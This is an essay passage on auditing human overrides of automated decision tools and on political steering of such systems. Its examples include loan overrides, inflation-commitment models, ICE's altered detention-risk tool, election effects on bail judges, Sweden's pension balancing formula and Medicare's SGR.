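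Even a long trial can mislead if it randomizes case by case whether a person sees the advice, as the Dane County trial did. Someone who sees the advice in half of her cases gets used to it more slowly than someone who always sees it. Wang and Baiocchi show mathematically that, when the system is right more often than not, such a trial understates the long-run benefit if people gradually follow the advice more, and overstates it if they gradually come to ignore the advice because of its mistakes. The first result assumes that people come to accept right and wrong advice equally. If staff caught most of the system's errors at first and later stopped, the trial could instead make the system look better than it is.

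In one proposed trial, some staff always get advice, some never do, and others start or stop on different dates. Comparing people who have just started with people who have had advice for months shows the effect of habit. Comparing people who have just lost it with people who never had it shows whether they have lost skill. This design needs many people. In simulations of growing trust, it estimated the overall effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation only with at least about 175 decision-makers if past exposure had a strong influence, and at least about 3,700 if the influence was weak. Few courts or tax offices are that large, but a small one can still keep measuring errors after its trial ends.

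### Auditing 200 overrides

Suppose a lender's system recommends approving or refusing each loan, and over a year its loan officers ask to override it 200 times. Of these requests, 120 are to approve a loan the system would refuse, and 80 are to refuse one it would approve. The log records the score, the recommendation, and the officer's decision and reason. The lender earns $1,000 on a loan the borrower repays and loses $4,000 on one that fails.

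To judge the overrides, the lender needs to know who repaid. It will find out for the 120 people its officers approved, but not for the people they refused. It therefore picks 40 of the 80 requested refusals at random and lets the system's approval stand in those cases. Officers know about this sampling, but not which cases will be chosen.

| Override requested | Number | Outcomes known | Break-even share | Share that were right | Effect of overrides carried out |
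|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve against the system | 120 | 120 | 80% | 85% (102 repaid) | +$30,000 |
| Refuse against the system | 80 | 40 | 20% | 15% (6 failed) | about –$10,000 |

The two break-even shares differ because a bad loan loses four times as much as a good one earns. Officers were right to refuse only 15% of the time, and the 34 good loans in the sample earned the lender $10,000 more than the 6 bad ones lost.

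Neither result is certain. Allowing for chance, the true share of good approvals could be from about 78% to 90%, and the true share of good refusals from about 5% to 30%. Both ranges include the break-even share. The lender would need about 200 sampled refusals to be reasonably confident that an observed rate of 15% reflected a true rate below 20%, so it should continue sampling for several years or pool its results with those of other branches.

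The reasons in the log may be useful sooner. Say officers based 70 of the approvals on a document, such as a new employment contract, and 65 of those borrowers repaid. They based the other 50 on a good impression, and 37 of those borrowers repaid. The lender made $45,000 on the first group and lost $15,000 on the second. It could require a document from now on, then check next year's approvals to see whether the pattern was luck.

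This audit covers only cases in which an officer objected. The lender would also have to approve, at random, a few applicants whom both the system and the officer would refuse, to find the good borrowers among them.

Letting the system's decision stand means deliberately ignoring a person's warning. The possible harm from a small loan is modest, but it falls on a borrower who can't repay as well as on the lender, so the lender should leave large loans out of the sample. It also can't use the sample to deny anyone a human review that the law guarantees. No organisation should measure its overrides by exposing someone to serious or irreversible harm that an official has specific grounds to expect. A court must not release a defendant whom a judge expects to attack a witness in order to test the judge's prediction, and a child protection agency must not leave a child in a home that its worker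 believes is dangerous. In such cases an agency can randomise the advice instead, or compare strict and lenient officials who receive similar cases. Even the lender should let officers exempt an application if they can name a serious danger to the borrower, and should count the exemptions, because the audit can't show whether those overrides were right.

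## Can politics steer automated systems without impairing them?

Most overrides change a single decision, such as a loan, an audit or a detention. A government can also change a system's goal or parameters, and so alter thousands of cases at once. Mayntz's reference article *Steering* defines political steering as a deliberate political attempt to direct society or parts of it, including the economy. For an automated decision system, that means elected or appointed authorities intervene in its goals, parameters or individual decisions.

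There are three well-known arguments that political steering does harm. They concern markets, central banks and society at large rather than software, but in each case a government wants to intervene in a process that runs by its own rules. The arguments rest on different reasons and don't all apply to the same systems.

### What a central authority can't know

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues against central economic planning on the grounds that nobody has all the facts needed to decide how best to use a society's resources. One person knows that a machine is idle and another knows that a ship has room for cargo, but this knowledge is scattered, short-lived and hard to put into a report. Prices let other people act on it anyway. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and firms buy less tin or switch to something else. They don't need to know that a mine has closed,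 or even whether supply has fallen or demand has risen.

A government that froze the price of tin would have to work out for itself which firms could most easily do without it. It would have to rely on statistics, and Hayek pointed out that statistics lump together things that differ in location and quality, and the right decision may depend on those differences.

This is a strong argument against overruling prices, but a much weaker one against overruling the automated systems in courts and tax offices. Designers build a bail formula from past records, and it stays the same until they revise it, so it doesn't collect what thousands of people know today, as prices do. It resembles Hayek's planner more than his market, and he thought the "man on the spot" should make decisions that depend on local circumstances. His argument therefore seems to favour the official who overrules the formula.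 The field evidence supports that only where the official has really learned something, as the tax inspectors in Senegal had and the property valuers in Dakar mostly hadn't.

Hayek also thought that local knowledge wasn't enough, because the man on the spot has to fit his choice to events he can't see. In a market, he can learn about them from prices. For a judge, who has no prices to consult, a risk score partly serves the same purpose by condensing thousands of cases she never saw into one number.

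### A well-informed government can still do harm

Hayek's argument depends on the government's ignorance. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government can do harm even if it knows exactly what its policies will do and wants what everybody else wants, because people act on what they expect it to do later. Suppose a government would prefer nobody to live on a flood plain, and announces that it won't pay for flood defences there. People foresee that once houses are there, the government's best option will be to build the defences, so they build the houses anyway.

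Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, analysed the same problem for inflation. Workers and firms agree wages on the basis of the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster, labour turns out cheaper than planned and firms hire more people. The government therefore gains from surprise inflation, but not from inflation that everybody saw coming. If π is inflation and πᵉ is expected inflation, both in per cent, its loss is

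½π² − b(π − πᵉ),

where b is the value of each percentage point of surprise. Let b be 4. A government that is free to choose each year takes πᵉ as given, because people have already signed their contracts. Raising inflation slightly costs it π per extra point and gains it 4, so it keeps going until π reaches 4. But people can do the same sum. They expect 4% from the start, and the surprise disappears.

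| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rule of zero inflation | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Government breaks a rule that people trusted | 0% | 4% | −8 |
| Government free to choose, as people know | 4% | 4% | 8 |

A government free to choose its policy ends up with 4% inflation and no extra jobs. It would do better with a rule it couldn't break, but once people trust the rule, the government would do best by breaking it. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that this is surprising because the problem arises even when all households are alike, with no greedy ruler and no conflicting interests.

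Political pressure makes the problem worse. Halac and Yared (2020) model this pressure as extra weight on output, for instance to make the governing party more popular. In the example, raising b from 4 to 6 raises inflation to 6% and the loss to 18. *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, by Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues, uses a more detailed model of the economy and also finds a large loss compared with a central bank that keeps to an inflation target.

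A government may keep a promise that no law enforces if it fears for its reputation. In Barro and Gordon's model, people who have seen the government break its rule expect high inflation for one year and then trust it again. Breaking a zero-inflation rule gains the government 8 this year and loses it 8 next year, so it will break the rule if it cares slightly less about next year than this year. The lowest inflation it can credibly promise is 4(1 − q)/(1 + q), where q is the weight it gives to next year's loss. That is 1% if q is 0.6, and about 2.7% if q is 0.2, perhaps because an election is close.

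This matters for an automated system only if people change their behaviour because of what they expect the government to do to it. Traders do this when they sell early because they expect a halt, and firms that expected a minister to cancel their audits would probably evade more tax. But a homeowner in Dakar can't move his house in response to a property formula, so a government could correct that formula every year without causing this particular problem.

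### Can politics direct another system at all?

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued in the 1980s that politics can't direct the rest of society even in principle. In his theory, modern society consists of systems that each work with their own distinction, such as paying or not paying in the economy, legal or illegal in law, and true or false in science. An event in one system affects another only after the second system translates it into its own terms. Organisations, including public offices, are closed in a similar way, because each of their decisions builds on earlier ones. Politics can disturb such a system but can't determine how it will respond.

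England's window tax of 1696 illustrates Luhmann's idea, although the example isn't his. Parliament wanted money from the owners of large houses, but the owners saw the tax as a charge for each window, and many bricked up some of their windows.

Luhmann's theory is a useful warning against assuming that an office will do what a new rule is meant to make it do. It is also very hard to test. When a government gets the result it wanted, a follower of Luhmann can say that the disturbance happened to produce the right response, so no outcome could count against the theory.

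Renate Mayntz and Fritz Scharpf, who together led a social research institute in Cologne, objected that only people and organisations act, not systems. A government can bargain with these actors, pay them or bind them by law. This is easier if they are well organised, because a union federation or a trade association can make a deal and hold its members to it. Scharpf compared how Austria, Britain, Sweden and West Germany coped with the economic crisis of the 1970s. All four were market economies, yet Austria kept unemployment far lower than Britain did, which suggests that the economy's own logic didn't settle everything. Scharpf's main explanation was how well each country's government, central bank and unions could coordinate.

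Four countries are a small sample, and they differed in other ways. Mayntz and Scharpf also accepted that national governments have since lost much of their control over the economy. They attributed this loss to political decisions to open markets to the world, which governments could have made differently, rather than to the nature of economies.

### Systems that politics built

Hayek describes the price system as something people stumbled upon and never designed. A year before his essay, the economic historian Karl Polanyi had given a different account in *The Great Transformation* (1944). Polanyi argued that Britain's free market was the deliberate product of decades of legislation and a great expansion of administration. Parliament enclosed common land, and in 1834 it restricted poor relief so that able-bodied people had to take a job or enter a workhouse. He considered later restrictions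 on markets, such as factory laws, mostly unplanned reactions to the damage the free market had caused.

Polanyi's history undermines the idea that a government stays neutral by leaving a system alone. Earlier governments chose the system's rules, and those rules favour some people over others. This doesn't refute Hayek, since a legislature can create a market and still not know enough to set its prices.

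The same is true of a formula, where it is easier to see. Somebody decided that a bail tool should predict missed court dates and new arrests, and not how many defendants would lose their jobs while in jail. In the inflation example, b measures how much extra employment is worth compared with stable prices. An economist can calculate what follows from b = 4, but she can't discover whether 4 is the right number, so choosing it is a political decision even when unelected experts make it.

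### Enough responses for the problem

In cybernetics, the study of control in machines, organisms and organisations, steering works only under certain conditions. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described one of them, the law of requisite variety, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Suppose an agency meets 12 kinds of case, and any single response has a different result for each kind. With only one response, the agency will get 12 different results. With three, it can get no fewer than four, because the number of results can't be smaller than the number of kinds of case divided by the number of responses. To get the same good result every time, it needs 12 responses.

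A minister who can only switch a benefits system on or off has two responses to problems that may take hundreds of forms, so she will probably steer it badly. Ashby's law suggests that she could get more responses by giving staff the authority to treat cases differently, or deal with only a few problems herself and leave the rest to others. Either way, she needs feedback on each change soon enough to correct it.

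Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, tried to put these ideas into practice in Chile from 1971 to 1973, after Salvador Allende's government had taken over many of the country's factories. In the design for Project Cybersyn, factories sent daily figures to Santiago by telex, and a program checked them for unusual changes. When it found one, the factory had a set time to solve the problem before the alert went to the next level of management. The government would deal only with problems that lower levels had failed to solve.

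Beer's design partly meets Hayek's objection, because it leaves most knowledge with the people who have it. But it never had a proper test, because a military coup ended the project in September 1973, when much of it was unfinished. The telex network helped the government move supplies during a truck owners' strike in October 1972, but that shows the value of fast communication rather than of Beer's alerts.

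### An override that costs something

In 1992 the political economist Susanne Lohmann published a model in which a government does better than under either a rigid rule or a free hand, the two options Kydland and Prescott seem to leave it. The government appoints a central banker who cares more about inflation than it does, and normally lets her decide. It can overrule her, but it incurs a penalty for doing so. She knows that in a bad enough crisis it would overrule her anyway, so she gives way just far enough to prevent that. Debelle and Fischer note in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (1994) that the central bank therefore responds proportionately more strongly to large disturbances than to small ones.

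A simplified version of the inflation example shows how this can help. Suppose b is 3 in nine years out of ten and 13 in the other, when a crisis makes jobs matter much more, so the average is still 4. People have to sign contracts before they know which kind of year it will be.

| | Inflation in normal years | Inflation in a crisis | Expected inflation | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid zero rule | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
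| Free choice | 3% | 13% | 4% | 3.5 |
| Zero rule that the government can break at a cost of 10 | 0% | 13% | 1.3% | −2.25 |

Breaking the rule gains the government 4.5 in a normal year and 84.5 in a crisis, so with a cost of 10 it breaks the rule only in a crisis. With a cost below 4.5 it would break the rule every year, and with one above 84.5 it would never break it, even when it should.

Free choice would beat the rigid rule in the table if the value of a surprise varied more from year to year. Orphanides (1999) likewise finds that when discretion makes policy more flexible, a rule is best only in some circumstances.

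A government that can set a penalty for overrides may also be able to remove it after people have signed their contracts. Publicity is harder to remove. Since 1967, Canada's finance minister has been able to overrule the central bank, but only by a written directive that the government must publish. No minister used the power in the following 50 years. This fits Lohmann's model, in which the threat of an override is usually enough to influence the bank, but it would also fit if ministers and the bank had never seriously disagreed.

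### The tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) detains people while the government decides whether to deport them. Its risk classification tool rates how dangerous each person is and how likely they are to abscond, then recommends what to do. An officer responds to the recommendation, and a supervisor makes the final decision. On 5 June 2017, ICE stopped the tool from recommending release and cut by two thirds the share of cases that the tool left to a supervisor without a recommendation. The tool then recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases. According to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*, ICE's parent department said the change brought the tool into line with an executive order by President Trump.

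*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compares decisions made just before and just after the risk assessment tool was altered. The share of people ICE released, with or without bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. Officers and supervisors mostly followed the altered tool.

Hausman reports that before the change, the officers overrode well over half of the software's recommendations to release people and almost none of its recommendations to detain them. He suggests that they detained people so readily because, unlike judges, they answer to supervisors. His data can't separate the effect of removing the recommendation from the effect of changes to the flight-risk scores.

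The Obama administration had earlier tried to steer the same office the other way, introducing the tool partly to nudge officers towards releasing low-risk people. In *The Human Factor*, Koulish and Calvo (2019) studied 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, during which ICE used 19 versions of the tool. They conclude that officials kept editing the scoring because officers objected to so many recommendations. Objections became rarer, but mostly in high-risk cases. Between an early version and the one in use before the 2016 election, the objection rate fell from 33% to 20% in cases with a low security risk and from 18% to 2% in cases with a high one.

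The tool also became stricter before 2017. Koulish and Evans (2020) report in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* that in February 2015 it stopped recommending that people have the chance of release on bond. They studied the New York area and found that officers there began to depart from the tool's recommendations in February 2017, four months before ICE changed the software. *Punishing with Impunity*, an article on the tool's history, concludes that officers' use of detention defeated attempts at reform from above.

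Politics therefore failed to steer this office towards release but did steer it towards detention. Luhmann's theory fits the failure, because the office absorbed the reform and kept deciding by its own criteria. Mayntz and Scharpf's approach explains both results. The reformers needed the officers' cooperation and didn't get it, while the later government wanted what many officers already wanted.

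Whether the 2017 change impaired the tool depends on what the tool was for. The change put the president's policy into effect almost at once, but the tool then gave the same answer in nine cases out of ten, so it did little to sort people by risk. By 2019, about 85% of the people in the New York area whom ICE had identified as especially vulnerable, such as pregnant women and people with a serious mental illness, were in detention without bond. That figure includes people whom the law required ICE to detain. Koulish and Evans argue that the law requires an individual decision for the others, and that the government therefore had no authority to detain them as a matter of policy.

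Even a government that has the authority to make such a change should make it openly. Talbert argues that US agencies may need to give public notice and invite comments before making one. His test applies to software that officials must use when deciding people's rights or benefits, if it prevents them from following lawful lines of reasoning and its output enters the record that courts review. Smaller adjustments wouldn't need the same procedure.

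### Elections and single cases

Politics can also affect individual decisions without any change to the tool. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow the tool's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct changed little, so the extra detention seems to have done little to improve safety.

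Fear of blame is a plausible explanation, since an opponent could attack a judge over a crime by someone the tool had recommended detaining. The extra detentions may also have been too few to affect the misconduct rate much. Either way, closer agreement with the tool wasn't a sign of better judgement.

ICE officers, though unelected, also seem to have responded to the political calendar. Koulish and Calvo found that as the 2016 presidential election approached, officers' objections rose from about 4% of cases to almost 14%, although the tool hadn't changed. On 26 September that year, the officers' union endorsed Trump. Over the 44 days that Koulish and Calvo examined, officers objected to 26% of low security-risk ratings. They objected to 43.5% on the day after the endorsement and 53.1% on the next day. Two days are too few to rule out chance or an unusual set of cases, but nothing about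 the detainees obviously explains the jump.

### Two formulas that legislatures softened or blocked

Sweden's public pension system has a formula that reduces pensions when money runs short. Workers and employers pay a fixed share of wages. Each year the system compares the value of future contributions and its reserve funds with the pensions it has promised. If the contributions and reserves are worth less, pensions rise more slowly than wages, or fall, until the system is back in balance. Parliament adopted the formula in 2001 so later politicians did not have to vote for cuts.

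The formula first took effect after the 2008 stock market crash shrank the reserve funds. Under the original rule, pensions would have fallen by about 4.5% in 2010, an election year. In 2009, the parties behind the pension system agreed to value the reserve funds at their three-year average, which let Parliament reduce the cut to 3% without suspending the formula. Pensions fell by another 4.3% in 2011, and the government lowered pensioners' taxes to offset part of the loss.

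The US Congress repeatedly suspended the Sustainable Growth Rate, a formula for doctors' fees under Medicare, the public health insurance that mainly covers people over 65. The formula, which dated from 1997, set a target for total spending on doctors' services based on economic growth, and cut the fee for every service if spending exceeded the target. Fees fell by about 5% in 2002. Congress then blocked further cuts 17 times before repealing the formula in 2015.

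Congress usually postponed a cut without raising the spending target to match, so the excess spending carried over and the next cut was larger. By 2015, doctors faced a cut of about 21%. Kydland and Prescott's argument explains why the threat of cuts had so little effect. Once a cut was due, Congress preferred to postpone it rather than risk doctors turning Medicare patients away, and doctors could predict this.

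The formula might have failed even if Congress had left it alone. A doctor who provided an extra $1,000 of treatment earned $1,000, while the resulting cut in fees was spread across hundreds of thousands of doctors, so no doctor gained by holding back. The formula measured spending accurately enough, but its only response to excess spending was to cut every doctor's fees, whether or not they had caused the excess. Ashby's law suggests that a formula with only one response will control spending poorly.

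Sweden's approach damaged its rule less than Congress's did. The three-year average applied to all future years, so it would also delay increases after a good year on the stock market, and several parties had to agree to it. Congress exempted doctors temporarily each time, by an ordinary vote that both doctors and patients welcomed. In Lohmann's terms, the American override was too easy. But Sweden also changed its rule the first time it hurt, and pensioners may reasonably expect parliament to do the same again.

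### Goals, parameters and single cases

The arguments against steering are compatible with letting politicians choose a system's goal. Kydland and Prescott assume that everybody agrees on one, and Hayek's objection concerns the knowledge needed to pursue people's aims. Elected politicians have a better claim than designers to decide whether a bail system should put more weight on public safety or on defendants' liberty. They can still do damage if they change the goal but keep the old formula. A tool built to predict who will abscond doesn't identify who most needs medical care, so a government that wants to protect vulnerable detainees would need different data. It would also need officers willing to act on the results, which the Obama administration lacked.

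The danger of changing a parameter depends mainly on whether people can adjust in advance. Where they can, as with inflation or doctors' fees, a change should take effect after a delay, apply in good and bad years alike, and be harder for politicians to make than passing an ordinary vote. Where people can't adjust much, as with the property formula in Dakar, frequent corrections are safer, and waiting only prolongs the errors. In both cases the government should publish what it has changed.

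Politicians have the weakest case for intervening in single decisions. A minister rarely knows as much about a case as the official who handles it, and she hasn't seen the thousands of similar cases behind the formula. She also has reasons to favour supporters or avoid a scandal. Elections, for example, made judges harsher for a few weeks without much effect on misconduct. A power of last resort can still be worthwhile if using it is public and politically risky, as it is for a governor who signs a pardon and has to defend it at the next election. But if a minister keeps receiving the same complaint about an automated decision, she should change the rule for everyone it affects rather than make exceptions for the people who managed to reach her.
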